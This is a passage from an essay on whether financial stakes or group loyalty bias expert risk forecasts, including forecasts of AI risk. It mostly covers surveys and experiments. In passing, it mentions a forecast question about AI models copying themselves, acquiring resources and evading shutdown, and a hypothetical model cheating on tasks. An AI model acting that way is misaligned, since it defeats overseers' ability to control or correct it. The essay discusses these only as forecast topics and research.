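Still, the managers were wrong about the shuttle, and one accident was enough to show it. NASA lost Challenger on the 25th flight. The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is about 0.8% at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, but about 0.001% at the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. That record therefore multiplied the odds in favour of the engineers' figure over the managers' by nearly 800.

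The engineers' estimate was probably too low as well. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report on a NASA study that recalculated the early risks with hindsight. The study put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. That would make the managers' figure too low by a factor of about 10,000 and the engineers' by a factor of about 10. The recalculated risks are also estimates, and if they are right, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a disaster. The successful flights that had reassured the managers hadn't made the shuttle much safer. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with its main causes.

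The main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, but that doesn't settle who was right about their risk. Even if the risk had been 1 in 300 per flight, as the Marshall engineers thought, there would have been a 64% chance of losing no shuttles to engine failure.

### Insiders who worried more

A stake in a technology doesn't always make people play down its dangers. The space shuttle's engineers depended on the programme for their jobs, just as its managers did, but they were far more worried about its safety.

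The molecular biologists of the 1970s are a clearer example. They had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, which promised to help their careers greatly, but they began to warn about the technique before most of the public had heard of it. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off some of these experiments, in case altered bacteria spread disease. Berg had already shelved one of his own. The researchers met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions.

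They may have worried more because they knew more. They may also have hoped that restraining themselves would keep politicians from imposing restrictions, or wanted to be seen as responsible. And they could have asked for a pause without expecting a disaster, since someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of starting an epidemic could reasonably want to wait.

The accidents they feared didn't happen, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. That suggests they overestimated the risk, although the precautions may have helped, and a small risk can easily lead to no accidents. If they did overestimate it, the insiders erred in the opposite direction from NASA's managers, and against their own interest in continuing the research.

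### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists who work for chemical or drug companies have a reason to hope that chemicals are safe. In 1992 Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published a survey that compared American toxicologists by employer. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's shorter account of it, *Intuitive Toxicology*, reports an "affiliation bias": toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

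Two later surveys repeated some of the questions. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) surveyed 150 Canadian toxicologists, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) surveyed 312 British ones. The table shows how many in each group agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans, and how many agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

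| Survey and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Canada, animal reactions predict human reactions | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Britain, cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Britain, animal reactions predict human reactions | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

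In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to accept that a cancer finding applied to people. The Canadian and British gaps are small enough that either could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to produce the same pattern three times.

The answers about animal tests in general make the pattern more suspicious. British industry toxicologists trusted these tests more than university toxicologists did, but when the tests found cancer, agreement fell by 22 points in the industry group and rose slightly in the university group. One would expect this from people who question a method only when it fails to clear a product.

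However, cancer tests have a particular weakness because experimenters often give the animals enormous doses. 85.5% of all the British toxicologists agreed that animal cancer studies overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Toxicologists in industry do more product testing, so they may have seen more false alarms. Agreement also fell by about 15 points between the two statements among British government toxicologists, who had no product to defend.

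In the British survey, the share of toxicologists who saw a moderate or high risk from prescription drugs and workplace chemicals was more than 15 percentage points higher in universities than in industry. The gap was also more than 15 points for suntanning and alcoholic drinks. Suntanning serves as a rough control, because a chemical company's toxicologist has no obvious interest in thinking it is safe. The gaps may exist because more cautious people prefer universities, or because the two kinds of work teach people different attitudes to risk in general.

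Gender explains a little of the gap between industry and university toxicologists. Women rated almost every hazard as riskier than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the university toxicologists but only 22.9% of those in industry. But even if women were 30 percentage points more likely than men to call something risky, the difference in the share of women would create a gap of less than 5 points.

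The surveys show that the evidence left a lot of room for judgment. The researchers gave the Canadian toxicologists results from four animal studies of one chemical, which an official US panel had already assessed. Only 5.7% agreed with the panel's majority on all four. The surveys don't show who was right, because they asked about a general rule and not about a chemical whose effects on people later became clear.

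### Scientists and nuclear risk

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) found similar gaps in how 1,011 scientists and engineers saw the risks of nuclear energy and waste. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. This held whatever their field. Life scientists were also more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers.

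Life scientists may know more about what radiation does to the body, and engineers more about how to contain it. They may also mean different things by risk. The life scientists in the survey strongly objected to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented, so some of them may have called nuclear waste risky partly because it was unfair to those living near it. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that whoever defines risk largely decides which option will look safest.

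An earlier report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, compared what appears to be the same group of scientists with other people in Colorado and New Mexico. About 25% of the scientists saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in permanent storage of the waste, compared with 35% of business association members, 56% of the public and 69% of the members of an environmental group. If sympathy with industry were the main reason for feeling safe, the business members should have been the least worried. What scientists know, or think they know, probably mattered more. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research, paid for the study.

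People can also have a motive to find nuclear power dangerous. Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, suggested that concern about its risks was partly a stand-in for broader criticism of American society. Pessimists about AI face a similar charge, that they really want something else, such as less power for big companies.

A later study compared groups with opposite leanings. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, surveyed 872 staff of US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long challenged nuclear programmes. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. The question was how very low doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. The threshold model, the most reassuring, holds that doses below some level do almost no harm. The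 linear model holds that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. The most alarming model holds that small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts.

The threshold model seemed most likely to 70.2% of the laboratory staff and 47.7% of the advocacy group's members. The gap fits their affiliations, but this reassuring model was also the most popular answer in the advocacy group, which had every reason to dislike it. A 2005 review by the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model. If the review was right, many people in both groups underestimated the risk, including a larger share of the laboratory staff. But the review is a panel's judgment about uncertain evidence, so it shows misjudgment much less clearly than a shuttle explosion does.

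Barke and colleagues expected selection effects to explain part of such gaps, and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists were presumably worried about risks before they joined. The groups also had different training. Engineers made up 47% of the laboratory staff, and life scientists made up 29% of the advocacy group's members.

The survey also asked which model the government should use to set safety standards. Excluding those who didn't know, about half of each group (53.1% of the laboratory staff and 50.2% of the others) chose a more cautious model than the one they believed. Less than 1% chose a less cautious one. The laboratory scientists' advice on safety rules, taken alone, would therefore have made them seem more worried than they were. Alignment researchers may similarly recommend preparing for a hard problem when they think an easier one is more likely, so their recommendations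 are a poor guide to what they expect.

### Asking experts what they want

Comparing experts by employer is an indirect way to test for wishful thinking, because researchers have to guess what each group wants. They can instead ask experts what they want. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts had judged how likely and how desirable various future developments were. They rated developments they wanted as more likely than those they felt neutral about, and developments they didn't want as less likely.

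This is closer to alignment forecasting than a card game is, since the participants were experts predicting an uncertain future. But the researchers didn't assign the experts' wishes, so the pattern could have other causes. For example, desirable outcomes may really be more likely, because governments and companies work to bring them about.

The difference shrank over the rounds, though it didn't always disappear. People who see that their answer is unusual may reconsider it. That helps when one expert wants something that the others don't, but if they all want it, the summary will only show each of them that the rest agree. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions could suffer when the whole panel shares a wish, and almost everyone who forecasts AI would like alignment to be easy.

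They propose a check after the survey to estimate how much desirability has affected the results. Decision makers would see this estimate alongside the usual forecast. In an invented example, a simple check finds that experts' probabilities rise by an average of 4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point desirability scale. A development rated two points above neutral and given a 60% chance would then be corrected to 52%. This correction assumes that wishes caused the whole pattern. If half of it came from people working to make good things happen, the right figure would be 56%, but the survey would not show this.

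### What a gap between employers can establish

A gap between the views of industry and academic experts means that where experts work helps predict what they will say, which is useful to know before choosing a panel. A committee of twenty industry toxicologists would probably have dismissed a cancer finding that a committee of academics would have taken more seriously, whichever committee was right.

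A gap between two groups' estimates can also prove that somebody is wrong, if both are estimating the same measurable rate. When one group says 1 in 100 and another says 1 in 100,000, at least one of them must be off by a factor of more than 30, whatever the true rate is. But this doesn't show which one, and the experts who seem independent aren't automatically right, as General Electric's forecast for Apollo showed. The reasoning also works less well for a single future event, since two people with different evidence can reasonably give it different probabilities.

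A selection effect alone can produce a large gap between risk estimates inside and outside industry. Suppose that, of 100 unbiased researchers, 50 put the risk from a technology at 5% and 50 put it at 25%. If 40 of the less worried researchers and 10 of the more worried ones go to work in industry, the average estimate will be 9% inside industry and 21% outside it.

If industry toxicologists had simply been relaxed about risk, they should have trusted or distrusted animal tests consistently. Instead, their trust fell sharply when a test found cancer, which is a better reason for suspicion than the size of the disagreement. By the same reasoning, the disagreement over suntanning counts against a financial explanation.

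A small gap between two groups' risk estimates isn't reassuring either, because both groups may share the same wish. NASA's engineers estimated a higher risk than their managers did, but they still seem to have underestimated the danger about tenfold. Comparing the two groups would not have revealed that error. Surveys that compare AI researchers at companies with those at universities have the same limitation, because neither group wants to die.

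## Do the stakes of AI experts show in their forecasts?

If money shapes what people believe about AI, staff at AI companies should give lower risk estimates than outsiders who know as much. If loyalty to a cause shapes those beliefs, AI safety researchers should give higher estimates than other experts and be slow to lower them in response to good news.

It helps to settle these predictions before looking at any forecasts, because it is easy to find a motive afterwards. If a company researcher says the risk is 1%, a critic can say she is protecting her shares. If she says 30%, the critic can say, as Andreessen did, that she wants her work to sound important. A critic who would accept either answer as proof of bias learns nothing from the one she gives.

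Most surveys ask for a risk estimate, which is only an indirect guide to how hard people think alignment is.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss the questions, but neither group changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

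In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI catastrophes more broadly, the median was 12% among specialists and 2.13% among superforecasters.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if financial interests biased the forecasts, at least if the AI specialists had more to gain from AI than the superforecasters did. Some of them probably did, because the tournament's experts included researchers at leading industry labs. But others worked at think tanks studying existential risk, and many of them presumably chose the subject because it worried them.

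The specialists also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for nuclear and biological risks. Neither owning AI shares nor loyalty to the AI safety movement would explain that. People who study a danger may know more about it, or they may have taken it seriously before they started. But the gap was much wider for AI than for the other risks, so something specific to AI probably also contributed.

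### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worrying about AI, and others that the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the institute tried to test these suspicions with a small group and much more discussion.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who in the tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and 11 worried people, whom it expected to give more than a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It began looking for the worried group by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.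 The institute paid them by the hour.

| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers | 9 superforecasters and 2 specialists |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range of estimates at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |
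| Median chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Median chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the starting gap doesn't show which professions worry more. The gap's persistence after so much discussion is more informative. The worried group's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. If motivated reasoning had multiplied the worried group's odds by 1.5 and divided the sceptics' by 1.5, it would explain a factor of only 2.25.

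Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the explanation that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other, because each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used.

Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible events before 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an average of 21.5.

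Long-term expectations mattered more. The groups nearly agreed about the risk of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years when these included a halved population or widespread misery as well as extinction. The worried group put most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

The groups also differed in ways that had nothing to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

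Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking and social incentives as other possible influences, but they didn't measure them. Some of their results are still relevant to whether people were defending a side.

Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, so they didn't reject good news altogether. However, three of the six explained this by saying that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. That news was welcome to people who had been warning about the risk, because it meant that others were coming to agree with them. Evidence that alignment was easier than they had claimed would have been a harder test. Only one of the six cited a change of mind about a factual argument, which concerned how often other species went extinct after humans appeared.

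The sceptics' median barely moved, but even an open-minded person who starts at 0.1% shouldn't expect to move far. If she thought there was more than a one-in-ten chance that she would later be persuaded to go above 1%, her estimate should already be higher than 0.1%.

Each group also said it would learn much more from its own side than from the other. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. This was one of the study's most informative questions for the worried group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it said the result wouldn't change their forecast at all. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried. Group loyalty would produce this pattern, but so would good sense, since people have little reason to follow a change of mind by someone they think reasons badly. Rosenberg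 and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but their data can't rule out the first.

The answers could also change a great deal with more thought. When the worried group spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030, most treated such events as a very bad sign. After about an hour, the median participant said the events would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe, perhaps because the world would react in time. Individual estimates, assuming the deaths had happened, ranged from 6% to 90%. In the laboratory experiments, wishes had more influence when the evidence was unclear, so they could easily have influenced estimates this unstable.

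### Predicting AI just in time

The sceptics expected AI to displace humans around 2450, long after everyone alive today has died. A date that late would comfort someone who found the arguments for danger convincing but didn't want to live in dread, so one might suspect that the forecast was motivated. But the sceptics expected slow change in general, and the date may follow from that.

An older suspicion is that people who look forward to advanced AI, often because they hope it will cure ageing, predict that it will arrive in time for them to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed a general version, the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy it. If that were true of AI, forecasts would depend more on the forecaster's age than on progress in computing.

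Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Sotala then compared the predicted dates with the years the forecasters could expect to die. According to the post *AI timeline predictions*, he kept 37 predictions for this test, and only six (16%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Coincidence could easily produce that many, because one in six would land in that ten-year window if predictions were spread evenly over the 60 years around the expected date of death.

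A second check is whether older people expect AI sooner. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive in the year they died, a 30-year-old would expect to wait 50 years and a 60-year-old 20, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in the same data. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but the difference is too small to matter.

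In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found a spreadsheet error behind another of the 2012 paper's conclusions, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The conclusion about experts doesn't depend on the forecasters' ages, so the error isn't a reason to reject the paper's test of the Maes–Garreau law.

The test rules out a strong and simple form of wishful thinking, in which people choose a date to suit their own lifespan, but not a looser form. A 40-year-old who wants to see AI will be satisfied with any date in the next 40 years, and the most popular prediction, about 20 years away, suits nearly everyone. People who are afraid of AI would want a later date, and a database that mixed hopeful and fearful forecasters could hide both effects. All of these predictions are also about when AI will arrive, not whether anyone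 will be able to align it.

### Researchers in companies and universities

The most direct test of whether money shapes experts' views would compare company staff with academics. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey close to this, in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and the share was about the same in industry as in universities. More mentioned the control or alignment of future systems.

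The researchers did divide in the expected way on a question about their employers' business. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of those in industry thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics held roughly the public's view and were even more likely than the public to want companies to get explicit permission from the people who made the material. Toxicologists' answers to some questions also varied with their employer, but the gap here is small, at about five points.

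So affiliation made a difference to people's answers about what companies should be allowed to do, but no visible difference to how often they named existential risk. This is only weak evidence against the money story. Just 3% of people named existential risk, so there wasn't much room for one group to name it less often than another. The question also asked what worried people *most*, and a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could still name misinformation because she sees it every day. And most people in industry, such as a researcher who improves a supermarket's inventory forecasts, don't have the kind of stake that Anthropic's employees have.

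Only 4% of the people the team contacted replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which also says that AI Impacts' own survey used better methods in most relevant ways. AI Impacts is a competitor, but a low response rate is still a problem. If a third of all researchers were worried about something and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, half of the replies would come from them.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 answered a version of a question about how likely AI progress was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

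The 5% median doesn't contradict the 3% who named existential risk to the London team, since a person can give a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about something else. But according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suspect that AI Impacts framed its questions to suit its funders, who include effective altruists and other backers of campaigns about existential risk. Readers can check part of this accusation against the question, which names extinction outright. That might make people think of extinction more, but the wording doesn't suggest any particular number.

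The people who work on AI safety do give higher estimates, as the loyalty story predicts. Before a 2026 summit on existential security, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* advised caution with that number because people who worry about the harms of present-day AI and doubt that human-level systems are close tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend an event named for existential security.

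Who chooses to attend an event can produce a gap at least as large, even without a salary or reputation in AI safety at stake. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event started. The audience had chosen to come, and more than two years of AI progress had passed since the earlier survey.

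Differences in knowledge may also explain the gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned. It suggests that the lack of knowledge lowers their estimates. It may, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the first few arguments silly will stop reading. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. That would take something like the 2023 collaboration, in which sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates.

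### Forecasts with known answers

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to judge because the outcomes of some are now known. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 were about how soon AI would do well on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Result that AI reached | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
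|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But the same improvements in language models helped with all four, so the right factor is much smaller.

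More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, since the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them.

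In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

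Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. For example, if most panelists ever agree that AI can outdo nearly all top professionals at non-physical work, the median superforecaster expects it to happen by 2047 and the median expert by 2050.

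Wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain why people underestimated AI. Someone who dreads powerful AI has a reason to hope that it comes slowly, but most of the panel doesn't seem to dread it. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and people who like a technology should, if anything, expect too much of it. A simpler explanation is that forecasters gave too little weight to existing trends. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that just continued those trends did better than individual forecasters.

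The climate forecasts look more like wishful thinking. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, and the specialists were further off. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but their forecasts were more accurate only in AI. The same enthusiasm could have produced both results, whether it came from wanting progress or from knowing the field better.

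Company leaders have a financial reason to promise rapid progress, so outsiders have good reason to discount what they say. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than those leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close. The panel underestimated progress on the benchmarks that have resolved since. This shows that people can discount a self-interested claim too heavily, though it doesn't show that the leaders are right about superintelligence.

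None of these results shows whose views on alignment are right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so identifying the best short-term forecasters wouldn't have settled the argument. The question about METR's tests may help a little when it resolves at the end of 2030. The median worried participant gave a 25% chance that testers would find models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If testers find those abilities, the result will favour the worried group's forecast by a factor of 25, and if they don't, it will favour the sceptics' by a factor of about 1.3. Either result will mostly be evidence about what AI can do, and much less about how hard it is to make an AI that wouldn't try to do these things.

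Estimates of catastrophe are even harder to score. After 25 shuttle flights, the record favoured the engineers' estimate over the managers' by a factor of nearly 800. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, that will favour the sceptics' 0.12% over the worried group's 20% by a factor of only 1.25, because the worried group also gave survival an 80% chance. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts.

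## Can a motivated belief be told from an unmotivated one?

Someone who hears a forecast about alignment usually can't tell whether a wish helped to produce it. Watching how the forecaster reacts to new evidence may not help either. In *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2025) compares motivated people with people who only do Bayesian updating, which means they change their odds only by multiplying them by the Bayes factor of the evidence. As *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* summarises his proof, if nobody knows people's priors (what they believed before seeing the evidence), every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person who has no motive, starts from a different prior, and ends up with the same beliefs.

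### Two people who both say 60%

Suppose Ana thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, so her odds that it is easy are 1:1. She then reads a study whose result was twice as likely if alignment is hard. That should lower her odds to 1:2, a 33% probability that alignment is easy. But she badly wants alignment to be easy, and this triples her odds to 3:2, or 60%.

Ben has no preference either way. He already thought there was a 75% chance that alignment is easy, which is odds of 3 to 1. The study halves those odds to 1.5 to 1, so he also says 60%.

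They match because a wish enters the calculation in the same way as evidence. Little's *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (2022) uses a formula like Mayraz's, in which a wish multiplies the probability of each possibility by e^v, where v is how much the person likes believing it. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the strength of the evidence in place of e^v. If Ana's v is 1.1 higher for "easy" than for "hard", her wish changes her forecast as much as a 3:1 study would. The factors can be multiplied in any order, so the 3 could equally be part of Ben's prior.

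More evidence won't separate them, because if the next result favours "easy" by 4 to 1, both will put the odds of "easy" at 6 to 1, or 86%. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little (2021) concludes that comparing how groups with different loyalties or priors respond to information "has no diagnostic value" for detecting motivated reasoning. He adds that the reverse is also true, so if Ana's defenders show that her reactions fit some reasonable prior, that isn't meaningful evidence that she has no motive.

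Asking Ana for her forecast before she reads the study would help only if her wish began to influence her forecasts afterwards. An observer would then see her go from 50% to 60% "easy" after reading evidence for "hard", which would look very odd. But if she has wanted alignment to be easy for years, she would probably have said 75% beforehand, like Ben.

Seth Herd accepts the proof but doubts that someone like Ben is fully rational. Two equally intelligent people can end up with different priors because of the evidence and friends they came across first, and each would have to assume that their own luck was better. So it's fair to ask Ben where his 75% came from. Other people can check the studies that persuaded him if he can name them, but if he can't, his prior might partly reflect what he has long wished were true.

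### Looking at the steps

Ana and Ben match because Ana's wish multiplies her odds only once. A wish that affects how she reads every new result can be easier to detect. Suppose a model passing a certain test should double the odds that alignment is easy, and failing it should halve them. If her wish also multiplies the odds by 3 each time, a pass will multiply them by 6 and a failure by 1.5, so she'll become more hopeful either way. That can't be right, because if both results would make her more hopeful, she should be more hopeful already. A pessimist makes the same mistake if she becomes more worried when a model misbehaves, and also becomes more worried when it behaves well because she thinks it must be hiding something.

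This would show that a person is reasoning badly, but the cause could be confirmation bias, with no wish involved. A smaller bias is also harder to catch. If Ana's bias factor is 1.5, a pass triples her odds and a failure lowers them by a quarter. Someone with no bias would react the same way if he thought the test was very demanding, and expected models to pass it 33% of the time if alignment is easy and 11% if it's hard. (For a pass to double the odds and a failure to halve them, those figures would have to be 67% and 33%.) To tell these two people apart, an observer would have to ask them before the test how often they expected models to pass.

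*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) recommends looking at the intermediate steps of an analysis, because motivated and unmotivated reasoning can lead to the same conclusion. In its example, two analysts read the same reports of election irregularities and could reach the same verdict, although one updates a strong prior objectively and the other searches for evidence that favours the result he wants. People take most of these steps in private, but published work sometimes reveals a double standard. For example, British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general but trusted them much less when the tests found cancer.

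### Experiments that separate motives from priors

A more reliable method is to randomly assign people motives, so that the groups have the same priors on average. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that scholars now mostly agree a test has to do this, though he thinks nobody has yet done it cleanly.

Experimenters can create a motive by paying people if a certain card turns up. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) used group loyalty instead. Earlier studies had compared groups such as Democrats and Republicans, who differ in what they know as well as what they want. Hubeny and colleagues gave people a personality test, falsely told them that their result matched the character of a randomly chosen nationality, and put them on a team such as "team France".

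In two experiments with 1,411 American adults, people more readily accepted information that suited their new identity than information that didn't. The groups didn't differ in prior knowledge in any way that could explain this. Herd describes the effects as small but highly significant, meaning chance is very unlikely to have produced them. The effects came from an identity that people had only just acquired and had little reason to care about.

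*Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* reports three similar experiments with 1,459 people. Participants were more likely to trust and believe a statement if members of their own group endorsed it, even though the groups were chosen arbitrarily. In the second experiment, motives to affiliate affected the size of this bias. People who work on AI safety, or at an AI company, have much stronger ties to their colleagues than these participants had to their groups. But they also know their colleagues' work, so trusting them more may be partly reasonable.

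Dawson and colleagues' card experiment studied how people test a claim rather than whether they accept it. It used a puzzle with four cards and a rule such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other". Testing the rule properly means turning over the cards that could break it, the vowel and the even number. In a pooled analysis of 228 experiments that Herd cites, only about 25% of people chose the equivalent of the even-number card. Dawson's participants were more than three times as likely to test the rule properly when it implied something they didn't want to believe, such as an insulting stereotype about themselves.

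The logic of the puzzle was the same for everyone, so differences in people's information about the cards can't easily explain this result. Prior beliefs could still have contributed. Most people think they have good reasons to reject an insulting stereotype about themselves, and it makes sense to look hard for exceptions to a rule one already doubts.

Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured people's prior beliefs and had them rate the methods of scientific studies. They compared these ratings with those from people who hadn't seen the results. According to Herd, people rated the methods much lower when the results went against their politics and beliefs. Prior beliefs and preferences each had a separate effect. The comparison is helpful because a study's methods are the same whatever it finds, although a very surprising result can be a reason to suspect a mistake in them.

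Little's argument shows why measuring priors still leaves some doubt. If a preference has already shaped someone's prior, a researcher who controls for the prior will also remove part of the preference's effect and underestimate it. But if the questions measure the prior badly, the researcher will attribute some of the prior's effect to preference. These errors go in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

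The economist Michael Thaler avoided the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) by giving people messages from which they should learn nothing. Suppose a researcher thinks a current model is equally likely to cheat on more than 30% of a set of tasks or on less than 30%. A source that may be reliable or lying then tells her the true figure is lower than 30%. Because she thought both answers equally likely, she should expect this message as often from a reliable source as from a lying one, so it gives her no reason to trust the source more or less. If she trusts it more when the message is "lower" than when it is "higher", her prior can't be the reason. Thaler's design also rules out some other errors as explanations, such as clinging to a prior or ignoring it.

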